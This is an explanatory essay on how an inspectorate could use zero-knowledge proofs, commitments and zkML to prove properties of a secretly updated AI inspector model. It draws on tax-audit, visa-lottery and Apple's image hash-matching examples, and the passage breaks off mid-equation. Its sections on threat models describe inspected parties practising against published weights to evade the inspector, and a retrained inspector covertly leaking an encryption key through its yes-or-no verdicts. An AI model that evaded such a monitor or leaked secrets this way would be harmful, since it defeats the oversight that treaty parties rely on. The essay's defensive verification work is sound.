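# Proving properties of undisclosed inspector updates with zero-knowledge machine learning

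## Why an inspectorate would hide an update and what it would have to prove

An AI inspector is a model that reads a party's confidential material and reports only whether the party broke rules it had agreed to. The inspected party might be a state under a treaty on AI development, or a company that has promised to encrypt its customers' passwords. An inspectorate trains, updates and runs the model. It will eventually want to retrain the inspector, and it may want to keep the new weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) secret so that nobody can practise against them. The parties had agreed on a specification, a list of properties that every version must have, but if the weights are secret, the parties cannot examine the new version to check that it meets the specification.

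Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s, let someone show that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Researchers have applied them to machine learning since at least 2017, in a field known as zkML. An inspectorate could in principle use them to assure the parties about an undisclosed update, if it can express what they want to know as statements that such proofs can handle.

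### A model as the trusted third party

The inspector is a new version of cryptography's trusted third party. Two people who want to know which of them earns more, without telling each other their incomes, can each tell a trusted friend, who announces the answer. For a question this precise, cryptographic protocols can replace the friend. Bruce Schneier's blog essay *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (March 2025) gives examples that those protocols cannot handle, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. He suggests that the pair could agree on an AI model, give it both plans, take the answer and delete the model.

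Schneier was commenting on a proposal by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, who call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model keeps no memory between uses. One of their examples is effectively an AI inspector. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely, and the business does not want the regulator reading its code. Both approve a prompt, and the model gets read-only access to the code and the database and can output only YES or NO. A YES alerts both sides. *If you can't trust then verify*, a design for policing an AI treaty, similarly has an auditor computer that examines a small sample of a data centre's traffic inside a secure environment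 and releases only a signed message that the sample complied with the treaty.

Schneier called the idea "still mostly science fiction". By September 2026, Duddu and He had built a prototype, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), that runs language models inside hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner. They found that the shielding is not enough, because a model can repeat or paraphrase the secrets in its answers. So they trained the model to resist requests for verbatim secrets and added a monitor that rewrites any answer still containing sensitive material. Leakage became negligible, and the model lost less than six percentage points on other tasks. But part of the protection is in the model's weights, so retraining could undo that part.

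### What disclosure gives away and what secrecy takes away

If the inspectorate publishes the weights of every new version, a party that means to cheat can download them, run the inspector on its own machine, and rewrite the incriminating files until the answer changes from YES to NO, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. It can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text move the output furthest. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models, though they might seem the natural choice for a trusted third party, let adversaries construct misleading inputs efficiently and offline.

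Cryptographers usually distrust secrecy about how a system works, because a good cipher stays safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Similarly, an inspector would not need to be hidden if it stayed accurate however much the parties practised against it. Neural networks have a poor record of withstanding such practice, so hiding the weights helps only for a while, probably until the parties have seen enough verdicts to work out how the new version behaves. The inspectorate then has to update it again.

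Hiding an update seriously weakens the case for trusting a model as a third party, because that case rests on access to the model. Schneier thinks Alice and Bob can reasonably trust a model because they can take it into their own lab and test it "a gazillion times". Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors before its first use. They also note that if the model runs in secure hardware, users can in effect use only models with known weights, because full attestation (the hardware's signed report of what it is running) is otherwise "impractical or even impossible". If an update is hidden, the parties can't test the new version in their lab, the earlier vetting covers only the previous version, and they can't interpret the attestation.

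The new version could be biased, for example because someone trained it to overlook violations in files from one country's agencies. It could also enforce a rule that nobody agreed to, and flag lawful chip research that the treaty never mentions. The accused party could not tell from a bare YES which rule it had supposedly broken.

An updated inspector could also leak secrets. A yes-or-no inspector passes on at most one bit per file, but 256 inspections are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key if someone has trained the model to answer according to the key's bits. This would raise false alarms about half the time, which the victim would notice, so a patient thief would spread the bits over many more inspections. An honest inspectorate has trouble defending itself against this suspicion because a dishonest one could say the same things.

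### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The parties first need to fix a single model that all the proofs are about. Otherwise the inspectorate could prove that one model behaves well and then use a different one in the inspection. A commitment prevents this. It is a short published value, often just 32 bytes, which the inspectorate computes from all the weights and a random number. Vadhan's survey for non-specialists, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (2007), compares it to a locked box that the sender hands over and opens later. A commitment is "hiding" if the receiver learns nothing about the contents from the closed box, and "binding" if the sender cannot later open it to show something else. No scheme can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so at least one of them always depends on some calculation being too hard to carry out.

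A commitment alone doesn't show whether its contents are any good, so the inspectorate also needs a zero-knowledge proof. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; idea first presented in 1985) defines this as a proof that conveys nothing beyond the correctness of the proposition. A prover makes the proof and a verifier checks it. ZKProof (2022), a standards initiative, distinguishes the "instance", the public data that the statement refers to, from the "witness", the prover's secret. To prove solvency, for example, a fund could use encrypted and certified bank records as the instance and its portfolio as the witness.

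Suppose, for example, that the specification lets the inspectorate decide in secret how many points documents and sensor readings each count for in a verdict, as long as the points add up to 10. The inspectorate picks 7 for documents and 3 for sensor readings. It wants to commit to both numbers and prove that they add up to 10 without revealing them.

The inspectorate can use Pedersen commitments. The commitment to a number $m$ is the remainder when $g^m h^r$ is divided by a fixed prime, where $r$ is random. With the prime 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, exponents wrap round at 11 because $2^{11}$ and $3^{11}$ both leave remainder 1. If $r = 4$, the commitment to 7 is the remainder of $2^7 \cdot 3^4$, which is 18. If $r = 9$, the commitment to 3 is the remainder of $2^3 \cdot 3^9$, which is 6. The inspectorate publishes 18 and 6. Neither reveals the number behind it, because for every $m$ from 0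 to 10, some $r$ would produce 18 and another would produce 6.

Multiplying two such commitments adds the numbers inside them, so they are well suited to proofs about sums and equalities of hidden values, according to notes by the Italian research institute FBK. The inspected party therefore multiplies 18 by 6, which leaves 16, and divides out $2^{10}$, which leaves 9. If the points total 10, all the 2s have cancelled, leaving a power of 3. The inspectorate knows the exponent $R$ of that power because it is the sum of its two random numbers (13, which wraps round to 2). If the points total anything else, the inspectorate knows no such exponent.

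The inspectorate must still prove that it knows $R$ without disclosing it. It picks a fresh random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of $3^5$, which is 13. The party replies with a random challenge, say 6. The inspectorate returns $5 + 6R = 17$, which wraps round to 6. The party then checks that $3^6$ and $13 \cdot 9^6$ leave the same remainder, which is 16.

This exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

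- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts. Here the algebra always works out.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with at most a tiny probability. An inspectorate that does not know $R$ can prepare an answer to one challenge at most, because answers to two would let it calculate $R$. In the toy version it gets away with cheating one time in eleven. Real systems use groups of around $2^{256}$ elements, and luck no longer helps.
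- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Anyone can forge a perfect-looking record of the exchange by choosing the challenge and the answer first and calculating the opening message from them, so a record of a real exchange can't contain anything about the secret.

Numbers this small guarantee nothing. Since $2^8$ leaves a remainder of 3, a cheat could replace 3 with $2^8$ and open either commitment to any number. In practice, soundness depends on nobody being able to find that relation between $g$ and $h$. Theorists call a proof with this weaker kind of soundness an "argument", although ZKProof and most zkML papers use "proof" for both.

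Because the record of an exchange can be forged, it convinces only the party that picked the challenge. Everyone else could suspect that party and the inspectorate of having staged it. An inspectorate that answers to many parties would therefore have to repeat the exchange with each one, or use a non-interactive proof system, in which the prover publishes a single proof that anyone can check.

### Which statements have such proofs

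A theorem first presented in 1986 extends zero-knowledge proofs from sums of two numbers to claims about the behaviour of a neural network. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, shows that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. A statement is NP if, when it is true, there is a reasonably short piece of evidence for it that a computer can check quickly, even if finding that evidence is very hard. "This sudoku has a solution" is an NP statement, because a computer can quickly check a filled-in grid.

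The proof of the theorem uses a puzzle about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and the puzzle is to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A prover who has such a colouring shuffles the three colours at random, puts the colour of each point in a locked box, and hands over all the boxes. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends. Because of the shuffle, the verifier sees only a random pair of different colours and learns nothing from it. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends, and the verifier picks such a line with a probability of at least one over the number of lines. They repeat the game with a new shuffle and new boxes each time. On a graph with 100 lines, a cheating prover gets through a thousand rounds undetected less than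 once in 20,000 attempts. In the digital version, commitments replace the boxes.

Three-colouring matters because it is NP-complete, which means a computer can translate any NP statement into a graph that can be coloured with three colours exactly when the statement is true. "The weights inside this commitment give the verdict NO on this file" is an NP statement. The evidence is the weights and the random number used to make the commitment, and checking it means recomputing the commitment and running the model. So the statement has a zero-knowledge proof, as theorists have known since the 1980s. The theorem is not a useful guide to how much computation a proof would take, and nobody would turn a language model into a graph in practice. Current systems write the computation as a long list of additions and multiplications and prove that each one is right.

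The theorem can cover only claims that someone has stated exactly. To prove that "the inspector is fair", someone must first specify which error rates may differ, on which files, and by how much. "The verdict was correct" is even harder to specify, because the rules are in ordinary language and the evidence is a heap of documents, which is why the parties wanted a model in the first place. Shumailov and colleagues admit that, for this reason, their scheme can never have full proofs of correctness. Their one experiment shows the opposite mismatch, with a model used for an exact task. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of its day, to check three-colourings of random graphs, which a few lines of code can do perfectly, and it was right only 35% of the time. It is sensible to leave the vague question to the inspector and use cryptography to prove exact statements about the inspector.

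### The auditor becomes the prover

In most of the zkML literature, the party being checked holds the secret. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the typical set-up, in which a company that runs a model is the prover and the client who pays for its answers is the verifier. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, applies such proofs to claims about a model's performance and fairness, so that outsiders can check them without seeing the weights. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, assigns the roles in an AI treaty the same way, with the state or firm that runs the computations as the prover and whoever checks its compliance as the verifier.

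With an undisclosed update, the roles are reversed, and the inspectorate has to prove things about its own secret to the parties it judges. The mathematics is the same, but a leak has different consequences. A software company whose proofs leak a little about its weights loses some commercial advantage, whereas an inspectorate would be helping evaders practise against the updated inspector, which it kept the update secret to prevent.

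Zero knowledge protects only the witness, so everything in the public statement is visible. A long series of proven verdicts or test scores would help a party build an imitation of the inspector to practise on. The inspectorate therefore has a reason to prove few and coarse statements, while the inspected parties will want many detailed ones. No cryptographic advance removes that conflict, so the parties have to bargain over it when they write the specification.

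In the workflow that Peng and colleagues describe, the client supplies the input, and the proof treats both the input and the answer as public. That suits an inspected party checking its own verdict, since it knows its own files. But its rivals also want to know that the same inspector cleared it, and they are not allowed to see the files. In a proof for them, the inspectorate has to treat the files as a second secret and refer to them through a commitment.

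Harack points out that a verifier may need to keep its tests secret, because a prover who knows them can "teach to the test". After the swap it is the inspected parties who have to guard their test cases from the inspectorate, at least until it has committed to the new weights. Test cases that the parties choose only after that moment form a challenge set. One feature of the usual arrangement survives the swap and helps: checking a proof is normally far cheaper than making one, so the inspectorate bears most of the cost and a small state can still verify. (Whether a party handed over its real files in the first place is a separate problem, and there the proof runs in the ordinary direction.)

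### Four kinds of statement

Peng and colleagues sort the zkML literature into proofs about inference, training and testing, and these three classes also apply to the inspector. Here $\theta$ denotes the hidden weights and $f_\theta(x)$ the verdict they produce on a file $x$.

A proof of inference shows that the model with committed parameters $\theta$ gave verdict $y$ on input $x$, that is, $f_\theta(x) = y$. This rules out the possibility that someone swapped the model or that an official overrode its output. If the model was biased from the start, its biased verdicts would still have valid proofs.

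A proof of training shows that the weights $\theta$ result from running a stated training procedure, with agreed settings, on a dataset that the inspectorate has also committed to. This can help address concerns about secret rules that nobody agreed to, because such rules would most likely enter the model through the training data. But it only helps if the parties can also learn something about what that data contains.

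With a proof of test results, the inspectorate shows that the committed model reaches a certain score on certain cases. For instance, it could show that the model catches at least 95% of planted violations, or that its false-alarm rate is the same for each party's documents. This is the nearest substitute for Schneier's lab, but it covers only the cases tested. A model can do well on ten thousand test files and still misbehave on another that contains a particular phrase.

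The remaining kind of statement is that the verdict stays the same for every $x$ in some region, such as all small alterations of a given file, including inputs that nobody has tried. In principle, such a statement could even address the leak, if the verdict stayed the same whichever encryption key the file contained. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a protocol that proves such statements about small alterations. It hides the network's weights but discloses the number and size of its layers.

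A claim about every input in a region fits the pattern of an NP statement less neatly than the others. A single counterexample refutes it, but if it is true there may be no short evidence to show, and deciding such claims exactly is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for large networks. PANDA avoids this problem by using a certified bound, a calculation that deliberately overestimates how far the output can move anywhere in the region. If even the overestimate leaves the verdict unchanged, the calculation is the evidence, and the prover can put it into a zero-knowledge proof like any other calculation. If the overestimate is too loose, the proof fails, and the inspected party cannot tell from the failure whether the inspector is fragile or merely hard to certify.

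## Secret audit rules and secret hash lists with provable properties

Tax authorities have long had a problem much like the inspectorate's. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may check new tax returns for features that were associated with evasion in earlier audits. If it published those features, evaders would remove them from their returns, and the features would no longer predict evasion. But if the selection rule is secret, an audited taxpayer cannot tell whether the rule picked her or an official with a grudge did. Even if the IRS published a rule, she could not be sure it was the one in use.

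*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how an authority could keep such a rule secret and still prove that it applied the rule evenly. The method comes from Kroll's 2015 doctoral thesis. The article is written for lawyers as much as for computer scientists, and its main worked example is a lottery program, not a large neural network. But as with an undisclosed update, the body that judges people holds the secret and has to provide the proof.

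### One rule for everyone, fixed in advance

The authority proves what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity". It must use the same rule for every decision, and must have settled and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases would come up. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers.

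The timing matters because a corrupt tax office could guess what an enemy's return will look like and then write a rule that catches it. The rule would not have to name anyone, since extra weight for one postal code, one gender and one birth month can be enough to single somebody out. An inspectorate that retrains its model after seeing a country's files could do the same, so the parties should care about the date of a commitment as well as its contents.

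In the scheme, the authority commits to its rule and publishes the commitment, A, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the US government's Federal Register. For each tax return, the authority commits to the return (B) and to its decision (C), then gives a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the return in B yields the decision in C. If it also gives the taxpayer the keys to B and C, she can confirm that they contain her return and her result. Everyone else can see that the same A is used in every case.

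If an agency only has to publish a commitment, it could publish gibberish and, when a court asked to see the rule, claim to have lost the key. The court could punish the agency, but it would never learn what the rule had been. An agency that must also prove properties of the contents of A cannot publish gibberish, because it would be unable to produce the proof.

Taxpayers can still infer a secret rule from its decisions if it is applied consistently. Suppose the tax office audits everyone whose deductions exceed 40% of income. The proofs hide the threshold, but once taxpayers learn that someone at 39% was not audited and someone at 41% was, they know it lies between the two. Auditing some returns at random helps, because an evader can then never be sure of avoiding an audit.

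Randomness also makes cheating easier to hide. A dishonest official can rerun the program until it picks the person he wants, and the result will look legitimate because it could have come up by chance. Kroll and colleagues would compute all the random choices from one short number, the seed. They would build the seed from a number that the authority committed to long before, a number from an outsider or from the taxpayer's own form, and something fixed such as her social security number. No single party could then control the result. The same method matters for an AI inspector, because language models usually generate text with some randomness, and an inspectorate could otherwise rerun the model on a file until it output YES.

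Their longest example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 residence visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who believe this. In the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year, programming errors and lax management led the State Department to announce wrong results at first. Publishing the program would not help, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. Under the proposed design, the State Department would commit to the program and all the applications, take part of the random seed from a public ceremony, and prove that the announced winners follow from these inputs. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it would still be difficult to show that nobody added invented applicants to the pool. An inspectorate's proofs have the same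 limit, because they cover the committed files whether or not those files are genuine.

Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before it is used in a polling place, yet officials have often run newer, uncertified versions to get a feature or a bug fix. Published commitments would have revealed the switch at once, because the new version's commitment would not match the certified one, but they would not have shown whether the new version was worse. Procedural regularity also holds only within a version. Even if every proof is valid, a party inspected before an update and one inspected after it do not face the same rule.

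### Apple's list of forbidden images

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos on their way to its iCloud storage service with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would not use the images themselves but perceptual hashes, short codes that are meant to stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple kept the list secret even from the phones that did the comparing. The underlying technique is private set intersection, in which, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains, two parties find out which items their sets have in common and learn nothing else about each other's sets. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

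Apple published the protocol but not the list. Its server has a secret exponent $\alpha$. A public function $H$ turns each hash on the list into an element of a group. The group is a larger version of the numbers modulo 23 in the earlier example about points. Apple raises each element to the power $\alpha$ and sends every phone a table of the results, together with $L = G^\alpha$, where $G$ is a public element. Without $\alpha$, nobody can recover the hashes from the table or test a guess against it.

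For each photo, the phone computes the hash $y$ and looks up the entry $P$ in the place where $y$ would be if it were on the list. It picks random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and computes

$$Q = H(y)^\beta G^\gamma, \qquad S = P^\beta L^\gamma.$$

The phone encrypts a small record about the photo with a key made from $S$, and uploads the record and $Q$. The server computes $Q^\alpha$. If the photo is on the list, $P = H(y)^\alpha$, so $Q^\alpha$ equals $S$ and the server can derive the key. If not, $Q^\alpha$ is unrelated to $S$ and the server cannot decrypt the record. The phone cannot tell which case occurred.

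Each matching record contained only a share of another key, and the server needed about 30 shares from one account before Apple's staff could look at anything. Phones would also upload synthetic matches to stop the server from counting the real ones early. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI* cites an analysis that disputes whether this would have worked.

Critics objected that no user could know what was on the list. Few attacked the cryptography itself. A government might press Apple to add a picture from a protest, and phones would start to match it without any change to their software. Two Princeton researchers, Kulshrestha and Mayer, had already built something similar. Their paper, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, presented protocols that can hide the list and do not tell users about matches. Two weeks after Apple's announcement, they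 wrote in *The Washington Post* that they had concluded the technology was dangerous.

Apple never launched the system. It had agreed to postpone the plan by September 2021 and had scrapped it by September 2023, according to notes at the start of the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. Apple explained in August 2023 that scanning would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to searching for others.

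### Approval, absence and eventual notice

Kulshrestha and Mayer later looked for ways the public could check such a system. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols and describes them as compatible with existing designs. One certifies that outside groups approved the list, another proves that a particular lawful image is not on it, and the third ensures that users eventually learn of false matches. The algebra of Apple's table is enough to show how such proofs can work, even in simpler versions than a real service would use.

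Apple had promised to list only images that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted, but a phone had no way to check this. To make this approval checkable, the service can show the unmasked hashes to these organisations, which compare them with their own records. It also proves to them that each entry in the phones' masked table is one of these hashes raised to the same $\alpha$ that produced $L$, so they know the table contains these hashes and no others. Each organisation then signs the table, and phones reject any table that lacks the signatures. This moves the trust from one company to several organisations, which is an improvement if they are independent. But few organisations can legally hold such images, and a government that can pressure Apple can perhaps pressure them too.

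The service could use a proof of absence to answer someone who fears that a well-known protest photograph is on the list. With numbers modulo 23 again, let $G = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, so $L = 8$. The list has two images, which $H$ turns into 4 and 9. The table therefore contains the remainders of $4^3$ and $9^3$, which are 18 and 16. $H$ turns the protest photograph into 13. The service computes and discloses the remainder of $13^3$, which is 12. Cubing different numbers in this group always gives different results, and 12 is not in the table, so the photograph is not on the list.

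The service could be lying about the 12, so it has to prove that it raised 13 to the same secret exponent that turned 2 into 8. It picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainders of $2^5$ and $13^5$, which are 9 and 4. The doubter replies with a random challenge, say 6. The service returns $5 + 6\alpha = 23$, which wraps round to 1. The doubter checks that $2^1$ and $9 \cdot 8^6$ both leave remainder 2, and that $13^1$ and $4 \cdot 12^6$ both leave remainder 13. If the service had used a different exponent for the photograph, it could not reliably pass both checks.

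Each such answer reveals one fact about the list, so the service cannot answer everyone. If it did, offenders would submit their collections to find out which images were not on the list. This is presumably why Scheffler and colleagues refer to particular lawful content. An inspectorate could offer its parties something similar by proving that the new inspector outputs NO on, say, a report about chip research that everyone agrees is lawful.

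Eventual notice deals with mistakes that nobody thought to ask about. When a harmless photo matches, staff may review it and dismiss the match without its owner ever finding out. If the service promises to tell her, her phone has to be able to detect a missing notice, because otherwise the service could break the promise without being caught. A crude solution would require the service to return $Q^\alpha$ for every photo after a fixed delay, with a proof like the one above. The phone would compare it with $S$ to learn whether the photo had matched, and a missing reply would itself be evidence of misconduct. But this would also tell offenders which of their images had gone undetected, so a usable protocol has to limit the notice to false matches. The inspectorate could similarly entitle an accused party to learn, a year later, of any accusation that human reviewers dismissed. The parties would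 learn something about the hidden version's false alarms from the number of such notices.

Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols practical and efficient, and a count of the operations supports that. A proof of absence like the one above takes about 100 bytes at full size, and a laptop can check it in roughly a millisecond. Masking a list of a million hashes takes a million exponentiations, or a few minutes on one processor core, and a single combined proof can cover the whole table because all the entries share an exponent. The code for Apple's system, *public-verification* (2021) from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses BLS signatures, which can combine many signers' approvals into one short signature.

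### Whether a secret rule can be legitimate

A tax office could decide to audit everyone who donated to an opposition party. It could fix this rule in advance, apply it to every return and prove that it had done so. Taxpayers would know only that they had all faced the same hidden rule, so they could not challenge it in court or vote against it. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. They say the same of software verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, since the specification may be unlawful or unwise.

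They answer in part that a rule kept secret from the public can still be shown to an oversight body, which can read and approve it. The commitment then lets each taxpayer confirm that the approved rule decided her case. If a dispute arises later, a court can order the authority to open its commitments. They also point out that American law often works with partial information, as when courts limit the disclosure of classified material, seal juvenile records and exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. But those cases usually have a judge whom both sides have to accept, and two rival states may not agree on anyone to read the inspector's weights.

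The authority can also prove facts about the rule's content, such as that it never reads the line on which political donations appear. Or the program could make each decision twice, the second time with the taxpayer's gender reversed, and the authority could prove that the results were the same. Such proofs partly answer the objection, but only for abuses that somebody anticipated and could define exactly.

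Other cryptographers have applied the same tools to secret government work. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits of secret records under secret rules. *AUDIT* covers court-ordered surveillance, which must stay secret for a time so that the target does not sabotage the investigation. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove in zero knowledge that those actions are consistent, and jointly compute statistics for the public. These proposals can expose an official who breaks the rules, but they can't make a bad secret law acceptable to the people who live under it.

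Hiding how violations are detected is less troubling than hiding what counts as a violation. A taxpayer knows the tax code and can obey it without knowing how the office picks returns to audit, so keeping the selection method secret does her little harm if she is honest. Apple's list was more troubling because it was used to detect forbidden images and, in practice, also determined which images were forbidden. An AI inspector's weights serve both purposes too. The agreed rules are public but written in ordinary language, and the weights determine what counts as, for instance, "unsafe storage" of data. An update might change that interpretation without announcement. Kroll and colleagues worry about programmers settling questions that the legislature left open, and they suggest that lawmakers put narrow, checkable requirements inside the broad standard. For an inspector, those requirements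 would go into the specification.

Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that the problems of trusting a secret list and the implementation "cannot be fully resolved by technology alone". That seems right. Their protocols would have made it much harder for Apple to secretly add a protest photograph to the list, but they do not address whether a phone should search its owner's pictures at all.

### Why a list is easier to prove things about than a network

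Proofs about a list work because a value such as 12 is either in the table or not. Each entry affects only one hash, so outside groups can review the list one entry at a time. If the service adds 50 hashes, the groups examine those 50 and can rely on their earlier approval of the rest.

Even Apple's list was exact only about hashes, and unrelated pictures can share a perceptual hash. A proof that the protest photograph is not on the list therefore does not rule out a false match between a holiday photo and a listed image. Apple computed its hashes with a neural network called NeuralHash, which programmers extracted from iPhones in August 2021. Within a day, others had produced two quite different pictures with the same hash. The network was the least predictable part of the system, and it was easy to fool because people had a copy to experiment on.

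An AI inspector's whole rule is a network, with no entry for lawful chip research that a group could look up or strike out. Retraining can change every weight, and a single weight can influence the verdict on many files, so reviewers cannot check only what has changed. Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, by which no general method can always establish whether a program has a given nontrivial behaviour. The theorem does not apply to a network that accepts only inputs of limited length, since someone could in principle test them all. This is impossible in practice because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $10^{4699}$ possible files of 1,000 words.

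On a single file, however, a network can be as exact as a hash list. Its verdict follows by arithmetic from the weights, the file and any random seed, so the inspectorate can commit to all of these and prove the verdict just as Kroll's tax office would.

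## Proving that each verdict came from the committed inspector

To prove a verdict, the inspectorate has to show that it did all of the inspector's arithmetic correctly. A model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 32 billion multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*, say that proof systems built for arbitrary programs slow a computation down by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. At that rate, if the inspector reads a file in one second, proving the verdict would take between one and twelve days.

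The fastest systems of 2026 have cut the factor to less than 100. They exploit the way a language model repeats a few kinds of operation, mostly matrix multiplication, a huge number of times. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves complete replies from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. The system uses the sum-check protocol for the matrix products and lookup arguments for most of the other steps. Most of its recent competitors use the same two techniques.

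### Rounding the model to whole numbers

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and a movable point. Proof systems instead use whole numbers that wrap round at a prime, like the remainders modulo 23 used earlier. The inspectorate therefore has to quantise the model first, by multiplying each number by a fixed scale and rounding to the nearest whole number. With a scale of 128, for instance, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47.

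Wrapping makes it possible to cheat. The numbers 25 and 2 are the same modulo 23, so an inspectorate whose calculation should give 25 could continue with 2 and still satisfy the equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving limits on the size of every intermediate number. Its prover works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 537 million, so it fits with little room to spare. Two older systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, use primes of around 255 bits, which prevent wrapping but make every multiplication slower.

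Rounding also changes the model. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the original on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two picked the same next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect looks smaller on whole tasks. The integer versions of two models from the next generation, Qwen3, scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam and within 1.7 on school mathematics.

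A proof about the integer version proves nothing about the original floating-point model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers this a basic flaw, since companies serve the floating-point model to their customers. An inspectorate can avoid the problem more easily than a chatbot company because it has far fewer files to read. It can make the integer version the official inspector, test that version, and use it for every verdict.

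### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Suppose one step of the inspector multiplies a matrix of hidden weights by a matrix of activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The inspected party wants to check the right-hand side without redoing the multiplication. It first reduces each matrix on the left to a vector. For the weights, it picks a random number $x$, say 3, and adds $1-x$ times the first row to $x$ times the second, which gives $-2\cdot(1,2)+3\cdot(3,4)=(7,8)$. For the activations, it picks another random number $z$, say 2, and combines the columns in the same way to get $(7,9)$. Combining the rows and columns of the product with the same $x$ and $z$ gives the single number 121. If the product is right, this must equal $7\cdot7+8\cdot9$,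 which it does. If the inspectorate had claimed that the bottom-right entry was 51 instead of 50, the combined number would have been 127.

This sum has only two terms, but in a language model it would have thousands, and the party isn't allowed to see the weights anyway. The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, replaces the whole sum with a claim about one point. The inspectorate draws a straight line through the two mixed weights, $a(y)=7+y$, so that $a(0)=7$ and $a(1)=8$. It does the same for the activations with $b(y)=7+2y$. Then it sends the product of the two lines:

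$$g(y)=a(y)\,b(y)=49+21y+2y^2$$

The party checks that $g(0)+g(1)=49+72=121$. It then picks a random $y$, say 5, and calculates $g(5)=204$. It still has to confirm that $a(5)$ and $b(5)$ multiply to 204. The inspectorate says that they are 12 and 17, and $12\cdot17=204$.

The 12 is a combination of the four weights, $8\cdot1-10\cdot2-12\cdot3+15\cdot4$. If the inspectorate committed to the weights using a polynomial commitment, it can prove the value of one such combination without revealing the weights. The 17 is a similar combination of the activations from the previous layer.

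An inspectorate that had put 51 in the corner would need a different curve with $g(0)+g(1)=127$. It might send $49+27y+2y^2$, which gives 234 at $y=5$, while the true lines give 204. Two different quadratics can agree at two values of $y$ at most, so the party, choosing from billions of values, will almost certainly pick one where they differ.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the party can check the result with a few dozen operations plus the openings of the commitments. Benno and colleagues cite an estimate that, with a protocol designed for matrix products, producing the proof adds only a fraction of a percent to the time the inspectorate needs for the multiplication. They criticise DeepProve for using GKR, a more general relative of that protocol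 that requires more computation.

In practice, the inspectorate derives each random number from a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of everything it has sent so far. It can't pick a convenient number because it has to fix its messages before it learns the number. Since the inspected party doesn't have to supply the random numbers, the proof is non-interactive, and every party can check the same copy.

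### Looking up the steps that are not sums or products

Between the matrix products, a language model performs operations that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. The best-known example is softmax. When the inspector processes a word, it scores every earlier word for relevance. Softmax then turns the scores into shares of 100% by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

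An exponential is awkward to prove but easy to look up. The parties agree on a table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the inspectorate proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose three words have scores that are 0, 1 and 1 below the highest, and the table gives ten times the exponential, rounded:

| Distance below the highest score | Output | Code (100 × distance + output) |
|---|---|---|
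| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 1 | 201 |
| 3 | 0 | 300 |

The inspectorate needs the first row once and the second row twice. In a method called LogUp, which both DeepProve and Sable use, it proves the following equation at a random value of $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-10}+\frac{1}{\alpha-104}+\frac{1}{\alpha-104}=\frac{1}{\alpha-10}+\frac{2}{\alpha-104}$$

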